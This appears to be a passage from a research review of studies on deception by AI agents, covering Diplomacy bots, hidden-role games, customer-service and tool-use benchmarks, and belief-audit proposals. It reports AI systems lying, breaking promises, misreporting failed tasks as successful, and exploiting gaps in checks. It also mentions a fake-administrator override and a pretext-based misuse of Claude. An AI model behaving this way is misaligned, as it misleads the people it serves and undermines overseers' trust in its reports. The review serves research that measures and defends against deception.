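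Cicero's success may have depended mainly on moving its pieces well and little on its messages. In 180 games among copies of Cicero, Wongkamjan and colleagues let some copies exchange full messages or bare statements about moves, and gave others random messages from old games. The best form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Playing as France rather than Russia added 2.8. Deception may still have helped Cicero to a crushing victory in the North Sea game, as Park and colleagues say, and talk could matter more against humans, who respond to it differently.

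An agent can also mislead without sending messages. Zijlstra describes a game against Diplodocus, a Meta program for the version of Diplomacy in which players may not communicate. Diplodocus, playing Italy, moved into one of his home territories, which normally means war. It then repeatedly ordered its units to support his, which had no tactical purpose and looked like an offer of friendship. When he started to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, it immediately launched a crippling attack. Requiring honest messages would not have helped Zijlstra, because Diplodocus sent none. An observer can't tell whether it had planned the attack all along or simply took an opening.

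### Language models and broken promises

Cicero needed special training on Diplomacy. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that describes the board in text, so that general-purpose language models can play without such training. They had four models from mid-2025 each play France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the models' promises, and another checked whether their next orders kept them. The average share of broken promises ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi K2, and it depended heavily on what the model had promised.

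| Model | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To join an attack | To support another unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Kimi K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |
| Mistral Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models break the promises that would most restrict them, but incompetence would produce much the same pattern. A model can stay neutral by doing nothing, whereas a support order has to name the right units and places, which the models often got wrong. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and three runs of the judge at different settings agreed only moderately. The figures therefore show that another player could not rely on these models, but not that the models meant to mislead anyone. The software has each model keep a private diary, so researchers could check whether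 it already planned something else when it made a promise.

In another experiment, every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and a model playing Turkey had to win them over by a prescribed method. Lies worked in 11% of attempts and sincere apologies also did fairly well, while appeals to reason, fairness or empathy achieved little. A fake administrator's command, presented as mandatory, worked in 31%. But Mistral Small played all the other powers, so the results may reflect that model more than language models in general.

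### Offers that are too good to be true

A player who receives a proposal can ask what the sender would gain if she accepted it, as the sceptical physician did with her patient. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, turned this question into a lie detector. It uses the part of Cicero that estimates how good a position is for each player. Let player j propose that player i make move âᵢ, and promise to make move âⱼ in return. Without the proposal, i would have played aᵢ, and aⱼ is what j might really do. If uᵢ and uⱼ are the two players' expected future rewards, the detector calculates

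- bait: uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, âⱼ), what i gains by accepting if j keeps the promise
- switch: uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(âᵢ, aⱼ), what i loses if j breaks it
- edge: uⱼ(âᵢ, aⱼ) − uⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ), what j gains from i's acceptance if j follows the other plan.

A small neural network combines these numbers with the wording of the message. In a test on 1,000 messages from games between humans, including 80 messages that the senders had marked as lies, the network caught 19 lies and raised one false alarm. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model that classified the messages directly, caught more than half of the lies but flagged 45.5% of all messages, so fewer than one in ten of the messages it flagged were lies.

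Wongkamjan and colleagues aimed to catch as many lies as possible, but their detector is useful instead for giving rare, trustworthy warnings. Two thirds of the lies it missed contained no specific proposal, so it had no moves to evaluate. In its one false alarm, Germany would have gained in the short term by betraying Russia but kept its word. Bait, switch and edge measure how tempting and damaging a betrayal would be, and a valuable alliance between honest players can score highly on all three.

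### Rewarding an agent for hiding its side

In hidden-role games such as Avalon, Werewolf and Among Us, some players secretly belong to a side that wants the others to lose. Everyone knows that such players exist, so a player on the hidden side needs the others to be mistaken about her aims.

Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, trained agents to do this with a method they call *Bayesian belief manipulation*. The agent estimates how an observer would update on seeing its next action, and gets a reward for actions that would make the observer less likely to believe the truth. If the agent's real role is r, the observer's belief in r is multiplied by

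ρ = π_r(a | h) / Σ_z P(z) π_z(a | h),

where π_z(a | h) is the probability that an agent with role z would take action a, P(z) is the observer's current belief in that role, and the sum runs over all roles. The bonus is −log ρ, which is positive when the action makes the true role look less likely.

The observer doesn't know the history h that the agent has seen, so it has to guess, and the agent has to estimate that guess. If an agent shoots at someone it could not have known was there, an observer has little reason to infer anything about its intentions from the shot.

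Their game, *Rescue the General*, takes place on a grid where players see only a few squares around them. Four blue players know where a general is and have to drag him to the edge of the map. A red player has to find and kill him. A green player only wants to cut down trees. Red can see the role of anyone in view, but the others can't, and nobody can talk.

Suppose one player is red, but a blue player thinks they are red with probability 0.2, green with probability 0.2 and blue with probability 0.6. The action probabilities below are invented for illustration.

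| Action | If red | If green | If blue | ρ | New belief in red | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk towards the trees | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | +0.69 |
| Wander about | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Shoot the general | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 | −1.61 |

An observer who is already certain that the player is red always gives ρ = 1, so the agent earns nothing by pretending to that observer. If the estimates were exact and later rewards counted as much as earlier ones, the bonuses from one observer would add up to the logarithm of the ratio of the initial belief to the final one, so the agent could not collect more by repeatedly raising suspicion and then calming it.

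Aitchison and colleagues trained four groups of agents with the bonus for red and four without it. Blue players gave each player's true role an average probability of 0.617 when facing red agents trained with the bonus, and 0.707 when facing those trained without it. Guessing from the number of players on each side would give 0.659, so the researchers conclude that the deceptive agents left blue worse informed than if it had seen nothing. The difference is in the expected direction, but the margins of error are 0.08 and 0.07, so that conclusion is very uncertain. With the bonus, red's average score rose from −8.7 to −7.2, on a scale where losing is worth −10 and winning 10.

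Without the bonus, red did not learn to hide its role. Either hiding did not help red much in this game, or red could not learn to do it through ordinary training. Green did become deceptive, although it got no bonus and had no enemy. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that blue became hostile to anyone who looked green because red was pretending to be green. A harmless agent may therefore have to hide its role when a dangerous agent is imitating it.

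### Training a language model to find the deceivers

Researchers have also applied reinforcement learning to language models in these games. Sarkar and colleagues (2025) trained players that discuss who the impostor is in Among Us. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to identify players who are lying about their aims.

The study used a simplified version of Avalon with three Good and two Evil players. Evil players know everyone's side, while Good players know only their own. In each round, a leader proposes a team of two or three for a quest. The team members secretly choose to pass or fail the quest, and it fails if any of them chooses fail. Players then discuss what happened. The first side to win three quests wins the game. One Good player, the investigator, has to name the two Evil players. A Good player who goes on a failed quest with one other person knows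 that the other is Evil, but usually the evidence is less clear.

AVCORP is a collection of 250 such games with 5,000 statements. A program set the roles, votes and quest results, and language models wrote the discussion. Each player other than the investigator was assigned one of 37 tactics, such as sharing evidence, cherry-picking or accusing the accuser. GPT-5.4 also wrote the investigator's reasoning for every round. This reasoning covered how each player's behaviour would make sense if the player were Good or Evil, and gave a level of suspicion. For strong suspects, it then covered what the player wanted the investigator to believe, and why.

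By the end, both Evil players were correctly identified in this reasoning in 93% of the games, compared with one in six by guessing. The writer didn't know the true roles, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose between two versions of the reasoning each time. When both versions met all its criteria, it picked the one closer to the true roles, which probably raised the success rate.

Saad and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to imitate the reasoning in 225 games. Next they trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for naming the right players and for suspecting Evil players more than Good ones. They tested it on the remaining 25 games and on 20 Avalon games between humans. The last column gives the F1 score, which combines the share of accused players who are Evil with the share of Evil players who are accused.

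| Qwen3-8B | Named both Evil players, AVCORP | Named both Evil players, human games | F1 in each round, human games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, asked for reasoning | 24% | 40% | 0.46 |
| Untrained, asked for tactics too | 48% | 20% | 0.43 |
| Trained on reasoning | 64% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Trained on reasoning and tactics | 72% | 35% | 0.58 |

The version also trained on tactics solved 18 of the 25 AVCORP games, as many as Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 16, Gemini 3.1 Pro 14 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 12. With so few games, and only one training run for this version, the order of the leading models could easily change. Still, it is notable that a small model can get this close to much larger ones.

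The effect of reinforcement learning depended heavily on the choice of rewards. An earlier set gave more credit for complete and consistent reasoning, but such reasoning about someone's hidden aims can still lead to accusing the wrong person. Training with those rewards slightly reduced the average share of solved games, from 36% to 33%. Training with the revised rewards, which depended more on the true roles, raised the share from 39% to 64%.

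In the human games, which are the harder test, training made the model's suspicions more accurate from round to round but did not reliably improve its final verdict. These games had six players and special roles that AVCORP leaves out, and human lies come with hesitations and changes of subject that are rare in the synthetic dialogue. The study also measures only whether the model can name the deceivers, and a player who names them correctly could still vote for their team.

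### When the rules do not permit lying

People who play Diplomacy or Avalon accept that other players may lie to them. A language model that breaks a promise to win may be playing the game properly, so the rates that Duffy and colleagues measured are weak evidence of how often the same model would break its word when buying supplies for a company. Players also expect deceit and watch for it. Outside games, people tend to assume honesty, so an agent could mislead them with less skill and do more harm.

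Park and colleagues go further, concluding from Cicero that AI systems can learn to deceive even when their developers try to make them honest. Cicero's invented excuses support this, because no rule of Diplomacy required them. But AI systems don't always learn to deceive. A reward for winning did not teach Aitchison's red agents to hide, even in a game built around hidden roles.

Cicero's silences carry over more directly to other settings, because they don't depend on permission to lie. A sales agent that may say only true things, and picks the ones that most help it sell, would also leave out whatever might put the customer off. Checking its statements for accuracy wouldn't catch this. Its designers would need to require it to disclose certain things, such as a change to a promised delivery date. An honest shop would lose little by such a rule, though in Diplomacy it would give away every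 surprise attack.

Detection carries over less well to settings outside these games. Wongkamjan and colleagues' detector requires a list of every available move and its value to each player. In AVCORP, the investigator knows that exactly two of the four other players are Evil. Suppose a detector flags 80% of deceivers and 5% of honest people. If half of the candidates are deceivers, as in AVCORP, 94% of the people it flags are deceivers, but that falls to 14% if only one candidate in a hundred is a deceiver.

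Saad and colleagues have not tested their model outside Avalon, but they cite a real case of the kind they want to prevent. Attackers misled Claude about their aims by telling it that it worked for a legitimate cybersecurity firm and was doing defensive testing, and it carried out their cyberattacks. Most people who say they are testing a system's defences probably are, so a model that refused them all would usually be wrong. It could instead ask for evidence, such as confirmation from the owner of the target.

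## Language models: predicting a false belief and acting on it

A language model that misleads someone on purpose combines several abilities. Suppose a model reads about the courier and the guard. It may be able to predict which gate the guard will watch. If asked to get the courier out of town unseen, it may also be able to choose actions that keep the guard at the wrong gate. If asked only to deliver her letters, it may mislead the guard anyway because that helps. Each ability needs its own evidence, because a model can predict a false belief without knowing how to use it, and a model that knows how may never do it unprompted.

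### Answering questions about a false belief

Hagendorff (2023), in *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models*, tested ten models on short stories in July 2023. In one story, only the narrator knows which of two rooms holds a valuable object. A visitor asks where it is, and the narrator points to the wrong room. The model has to say where the visitor will look. GPT-4 was right 99% of the time, although a model could also pass by repeating the room that the narrator pointed to. A harder version adds a belief about the narrator's plans. A third person has warned the visitor that the narrator plans to trick him, so he can be expected to look in the other room. GPT-4 still got 95% right, while older models such as BLOOM scored close to chance.

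Hagendorff's stories were new, but models learn from text that contains many similar ones. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the story with a word game. Two players, each with a profession, have to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. For example, a baker and a farmer might have to choose from "oven", "tractor", "wheat" and "time".

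- If each knows the other's profession, the natural choice is "wheat", which suits both.
- If only the baker knows the other's profession, both should choose "tractor". The farmer has no reason to think of ovens, and he knows that the baker can adapt to him.
- If neither knows, both should choose "time", which has nothing to do with either job.

Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two conditions. In the second condition, most of the other 13 models made it in only 20–30% of games, usually because the player who knew more didn't account for how little the other knew. In the third, most models almost always failed unless the prompt told them to think about what their partner knew, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without that help. The game shows that many models confuse what they know with what their partner knows. But the game tests ignorance of a fact,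 and neither player holds a false belief.

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used repeated games in which an opponent forms expectations about a player's next move. These expectations concern planned actions, so they are closer to beliefs about aims. In the inspection game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The models and 67 people played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that adapted to what they seemed to expect. GPT-5 earned an average of 26.6 per round, about as much as the people did. GPT-4.1 earned 18.5, DeepSeek 18.0 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 14.2.

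The weaker models did much better when they had to predict the employer's choice before each move.

| Model | Average payoff, ordinary prompt | Average payoff, predicting first | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | better than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | no different from chance |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | worse than chance |

Sohail and colleagues credit the improvement to better reasoning about the opponent. That may be true of GPT-4.1, but DeepSeek's payoff rose by 7 points even though its predictions were no better than chance. Players who changed their choice more often also tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped partly by making the models harder to predict. A high score in a strategic game is therefore weak evidence that a player understands its opponent.

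Stronger evidence comes from rock–paper–scissors against programs of three different depths. Sohail and colleagues report that GPT-5 adjusted its own depth to each opponent and did better than the human players. They renamed the three moves J, Q and Z so that habits learned from text about the game would not affect how the models played.

### Bringing a false belief about

Hagendorff also asked models to act. The visitor was now a burglar, and the model had to protect the valuable object by choosing which room to point to. GPT-4 pointed to the wrong room 98% of the time. If the burglar expects a trick, the best answer is the truth, as it was for Crawford's senders when they faced inverters. GPT-4 told the truth in only 12% of these cases, although it had correctly predicted where a forewarned visitor would look 95% of the time. A prompt to think step by step about everyone's intentions, beliefs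 and knowledge raised the 12% to 70%. This task comes close to the basic structure, with the model as the informed agent and the burglar, who expects a lie, as the agent mistaken about what the model will do.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) uses a task without conversation. A model receives a description of what certain characters should believe and has to bring about those beliefs by moving people and objects around a building. It can send a character into or out of a room, move an object to another room, put it in a container or take it out, and change an object's properties, such as a minibar's temperature. The characters go where the model sends them and otherwise only watch.

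To make Liam believe that a clock is in the cupboard when it is in the drawer, the model can put the clock in the cupboard while Liam is in the room, send him out, and move it to the drawer. To make Ava wrongly think that Liam believes the clock is in the cupboard, the model can let both of them see it there, send only Ava out, and move it to the drawer while Liam watches.

The researchers started with 24 basic goals and combined them in twos and threes, bringing the total to 120. They placed each goal in five settings (a government building, a hospital, a hotel, a military base and a wedding reception), which gave 600 tasks. A model passed only if every part of the goal was true at the end. In a second version of each task, the model read a story in which the goal came about and answered questions about who believed what. The table covers the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, with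 percentages calculated from the reported counts.

| Model | Answered all the questions | Brought the beliefs about |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

Forty online volunteers, paid a small amount, also did 15 tasks each by dragging figures around a screen, after passing two easy practice tasks. They scored below GPT-5 and above Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the difference from Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not statistically clear. They were not experts in deception, so their scores may not show how well skilled people would do.

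The three models in the middle of the table did much worse at acting than at answering questions. GPT-5 did about equally well at both, but its successes weren't all on the same tasks. It brought about the required beliefs in 82% of the tasks whose questions it had answered correctly and in 73% of those whose questions it had got wrong. Slater and colleagues can't say why, though they suggest that training models to act as agents may help them with tasks that require acting. Acting may also have been easier for GPT-5 because it could choose its own simple sequence of events, while the questions were about a sequence someone else had chosen.

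Goals with more parts were harder for both people and models, and GPT-5's pass rate fell to between 60% and 70% when a goal had three or more. The older models did worse when a goal involved one character's belief about another's belief, but for people and the newer models, these goals were about as hard as the others. Slater and colleagues also report that models' scores varied more from one setting to another than people's did. The evidence for this is weak on the false-belief tasks, because each setting had only 88 of them and GPT-5's scores varied by about as much as chance alone would produce.

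All the models that could do the tasks were worse at creating false beliefs than true ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of passing a false-belief task were about a sixth of its odds of passing one with only true beliefs. Slater and colleagues call this a positive sign for safety, since it suggests that models are better at informing than at deceiving. But people showed the same gap, probably because creating a false belief requires controlling what someone doesn't see. The gap was also much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable model, so it may not last as models improve.

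The study is good evidence that GPT-5 can keep track of who has seen what and plan around it, because it is hard to satisfy several such goals by accident. All the beliefs were about where people and things were, or about what one person thought another believed about those locations. The characters never wonder why they have to leave the room just before the clock moves. A real person in Liam's position might, and the informed agent would then have to hide its aim as well as the clock.

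### Misleading someone without instructions

Researchers gave the models in these tests a goal that required someone else to hold a false belief. To show that a model would mislead someone unprompted, researchers have to give it a goal that doesn't require this and rule out the possibility that the model was itself mistaken.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) does this with customer-service agents. In one case, company policy entitles a customer to a refund to her card. The researchers show the model the policy and her record and ask, with no customer present, whether she is owed the refund. If the model answers correctly, it then talks to the customer, who is played by another program. In the test of unprompted lying, the model has private instructions that favour keeping the money in the company but never mention lying. In another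 condition, the instructions tell it to deny the refund and invent a reason. The study covers 18 models and eight kinds of business, from airlines to debt collection. The table shows averages over customers with different levels of trust.

| Model | Lied with only an incentive | Lied when told to |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 37% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 4% | 83% |
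| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 86% |

Across all 18 models, the average lying rate was about 24% with only an incentive and 69% with instructions to lie. MiniMax-M2.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash could clearly lie but seldom did so without instructions. These figures may understate how often models misled customers, because the judge had to quote a specific false claim to count a lie. An agent that never mentioned the refund, as Cicero might have done, would not be counted as lying.

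The preliminary question shows that the model knew what the company owed, so its denial wasn't an accident, but it doesn't show that the model considered what the customer believed. A model that did might lie more to a trusting customer, but lying was about equally common at every level of trust. Among the 11 models that lied most, trust affected only whether their lies succeeded. With just an incentive, 18% of lies to distrustful customers succeeded, compared with 58% of lies to trusting ones. The similar lying rates are only weak evidence that the models ignored the customer's beliefs, because nobody told them how trusting she was and they may have lied before she showed any suspicion.

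*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared nine newer models on 1,532 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair have the same facts, files and tools, but one adds a reason to mislead, which can be a threat, a reward, a gap in the checks or a conflict between two demands. For example, an agent may have to report on a failed download, and a deceptive agent reports that it worked.

| Kind of task | Average deception rate, ordinary version | Average deception rate, with a reason to mislead |
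|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting results | 10% | 51% |
| Writing and testing code | 10% | 37% |
| Long projects with changing facts | 31% | 87% |

Grok 4.5 deceived in only 3% of ordinary long projects, but in almost all long projects that gave it an added reason to deceive. In a separate test of Claude Opus 5, adding temptations reduced deception. The model deceived in 59% of cases when offered only a reward, but in 19% when the test also included a threat, a conflict and a gap in the checks. With all four present, it usually refused the task. Xu and colleagues suggest that such a combination makes the attempt to corrupt the model obvious.

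In every task the agent had access to the relevant facts, but the researchers did not first ask whether it had understood them. Four of the nine models gave deceptive reports in over half of the ordinary long projects, where they had no special reason to deceive, so some of those reports may have been mistakes. Comparing the two versions in each pair is more convincing, because an agent would be equally likely to lose track of a fact in either version unless the added text distracted it. However, some of the added reasons to deceive are close to orders. In one, a department requires an agent to keep its original conclusion without reopening the review, even though the evidence now contradicts that conclusion.

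Xu and colleagues score whether an agent's report matches the facts, not whether the agent represented its reader's beliefs. Agents misreported tool results more often when the prompt revealed a gap in the checks, for instance by saying that the system trusted their account. They therefore responded to what the reader could find out, which weakly suggests that they represented the reader's beliefs. But they could also have learned that people cut corners when nobody is checking, without working out what this reader would believe.

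In both benchmarks, the researchers scored false claims about facts, such as a refund or a download. The customer or reader may also wrongly believe that the agent is trying to give an honest account, but neither study measured this. Hidden aims are central to *CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026). In its simplified New York, 150 "blue" agents try to reach a destination while 100 "red" agents try to talk them into passing advertising billboards, and nobody can see who is who. A blue agent that follows a red agent's directions probably believes, wrongly, that the red agent is trying to help.

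Sinha and colleagues trained both sides over ten rounds, and the share of blue agents that reached their destination rose from 46% to 57%. Even in the blue agents' best round, 71% of them passed a billboard, although they rejected more than 90% of direct suggestions to go to one. Repeated suggestions could explain this, since an agent that follows one bad suggestion in ten has a 72% chance of following at least one out of twelve. But the 71% also includes any agents that passed a billboard without following a suggestion.

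The red agents had instructions to manipulate, so the simulation provides little evidence about unprompted deception. It also measures only where the blue agents went, not what they believed or what the red agents thought the blue agents believed.

### A model of other minds or a learned pattern

People disagree about whether a language model that passes these tests represents what others believe or has only learned how such situations usually turn out. Keller and Eisenmann review the dispute in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 did as well as people on false-belief tasks, but it had probably seen those tasks during training. Kosinski therefore used forty new tasks, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children.

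Ullman objected that small changes to the stories could make a model fail. In a standard story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 failed to recognise that this changed the character's belief. Pi and colleagues replied that many such errors are about the physical world. When they stated that a transparent bag lets a person see what is inside, the model often answered correctly. Their reply explains some of the failures, but a story that says the character can see the popcorn also nearly states the answer.

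Keller and Eisenmann reject the argument that a system trained to predict the next word can only repeat patterns. They have a point, since a simple training goal doesn't determine how a system learns to meet it. But this only shows that a language model could represent other minds. Whether a particular model does is still an open question.

A researcher could look for evidence that an agent represents other people's beliefs by changing what one person believes and keeping everything else the same. For example, a customer-service agent might have the same reason to lie to two customers but have seen only one of them read the refund policy. If it represents their beliefs, it should lie less to the customer who read the policy, or lie to her about something the policy doesn't cover, while an agent that has only learned that companies deny refunds should tell both customers the same thing.

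If a model has a single representation of someone's belief, it should be able to use that representation for different purposes. GPT-4 failed this test in 2023. It could predict what a forewarned visitor would do but couldn't choose what to tell a forewarned burglar. GPT-5's results are harder to interpret. Its success at acting on new combinations of goals is evidence against simple memorisation, but its answers about beliefs were only loosely connected to its ability to produce those beliefs.

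In a small pilot, *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception* examined two models' internal activity as they answered questions about whether a customer was entitled to something. In one model, a signal that distinguished entitled from unentitled customers was readable before the model answered. In both, the signal was weaker when the instructions told the model to deny the claim. This signal carries information about the entitlement. To show that a model represents the customer's belief, researchers would need to find a separate signal for that belief, alter that signal, and see whether the model changed what it told her.

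Which explanation is right makes little difference to the customer, because a learned pattern that works in most conversations will mislead most customers. It matters more for predicting what the model will do in an unfamiliar situation. A model that has only learned a pattern should fail when the situation no longer resembles its training, while one that represents beliefs could adapt its lie to a customer who has read the policy.

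### When AI agents talk to each other

Companies increasingly use language models to deal with other language models. Suppose a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent negotiate while running on the same model. The supplier's agent could try ten versions of an offer on a spare copy and send the one that was most convincing to the copy. It would have much more information about how its opponent reasons than the courier had about the guard.

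Sharing a model doesn't reveal a partner's aims, however, because these depend largely on its instructions. The red and blue agents in Sinha and colleagues' city, for example, all ran on the same model before training began. Sharing a model also doesn't guarantee that agents will understand each other. Judging by the number of games in Rocca and colleagues' study, each model played with a copy of itself, and most pairs still failed to coordinate. Each copy tended to assume that its partner knew what it knew. A buyer's agent with no hidden agenda could likewise wrongly assume that its copy has none.

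Partners could let each other inspect their records. If the buyer's agent could read the supplier's instructions and plans, it would no longer have to guess what the supplier wanted. But if the supplier's agent expected its records to be read, it might record a harmless plan and follow a different one. The record would then be no more reliable than an unverified claim, unless something outside the agent's control produced it or tied it to the final offer.

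If only the supplier's agent can read the other agent's records, inspection makes the problem worse. The supplier's agent would learn exactly what the buyer's agent believes about it, which is the knowledge an informed agent needs.

Records can also be hard to interpret. Sinha and colleagues gave three language models the blue agents' routes and internal reasoning, and asked them to judge whether each agent was heading for its destination and how well it had resisted manipulation. The models agreed fairly well about the destination (0.65) but very little about manipulation (0.20), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

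A more structured record might make manipulation easier to find. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, propose that agents log every change in what they believe. They make no claim that language models have beliefs like people's, and use the word for stored commitments that affect what an agent does. Each entry has the form

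b = (v, u, e, s, r),

where v is the strength of the belief, u is its uncertainty, e is the evidence for it, s is the reliability of the source, and r is how vulnerable the belief is to manipulation. A "cognitive firewall" rejects a change that is large, has little evidence behind it and depends mainly on a vulnerable belief.

The proposal's example from the game Werewolf shows how it could help with a mistake about aims. A player who is secretly a wolf accuses a fellow wolf, and the group votes that wolf out. The villagers wrongly conclude that the accuser is on their side. The accusation is true, so a check for false statements would find nothing wrong. Under the proposal, the villagers' log would record the evidence that the accused player was a wolf separately from their trust in the accuser.

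Suppose the villagers initially think the accuser has a one in three chance of being a wolf. If wolves never accused each other, the accusation would clear the accuser. But if a wolf would correctly accuse another wolf with probability 0.2, and a villager would do so with probability 0.4, the chance that the accuser is a wolf falls only to one in five. The log doesn't contain these probabilities, but an auditor can use it to examine why the villagers' trust rose so much.

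Li and colleagues also want agents to discount agreement that may not be independent. They propose multiplying the influence of a group's opinion by a number between 0 and 1, which falls if the group's members seem to be coordinating or repeating the same source. This matters especially when the members share a model. Suppose each of ten agents is twice as likely to endorse an honest supplier as a dishonest one. Ten independent endorsements multiply the odds of honesty by 1,024, but endorsements from ten copies of one model that read the same document and reach the same verdict only double them.

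The evidence for the proposal is preliminary. Li and colleagues simulated the Werewolf trick, but they assumed how beliefs would change, so the simulation mainly illustrates the idea. They also built a prototype. On 1,013 cases of deception involving images and text, it reduced unsafe responses from 68% to 8% and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless ones. In 400 attacks on agents' tools and memory, it reduced the share that succeeded from 6.5% to zero. Neither test measured whether an agent ended up with a correct belief about a partner's aims.

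A language model also proposes the log's entries. If a persuasive message fools that model, it may record weak evidence as strong and an unreliable source as trustworthy. The log would then be most useful afterwards, for tracing a bad decision back to the message that caused it.

The proposal could also help a deceiver. One of its components lets an agent simulate how its opponent's beliefs will change and pick the message that moves them closest to a target. The message has to rest on the agent's own evidence, but an agent can still mislead a partner by choosing which true things to say, as Cicero's silences showed. Li and colleagues recognise that a record of which beliefs are easy to manipulate could be misused. The buyer's log would show the supplier's agent which beliefs to target, so an independent auditor should have access to it, but not the supplier's agent.
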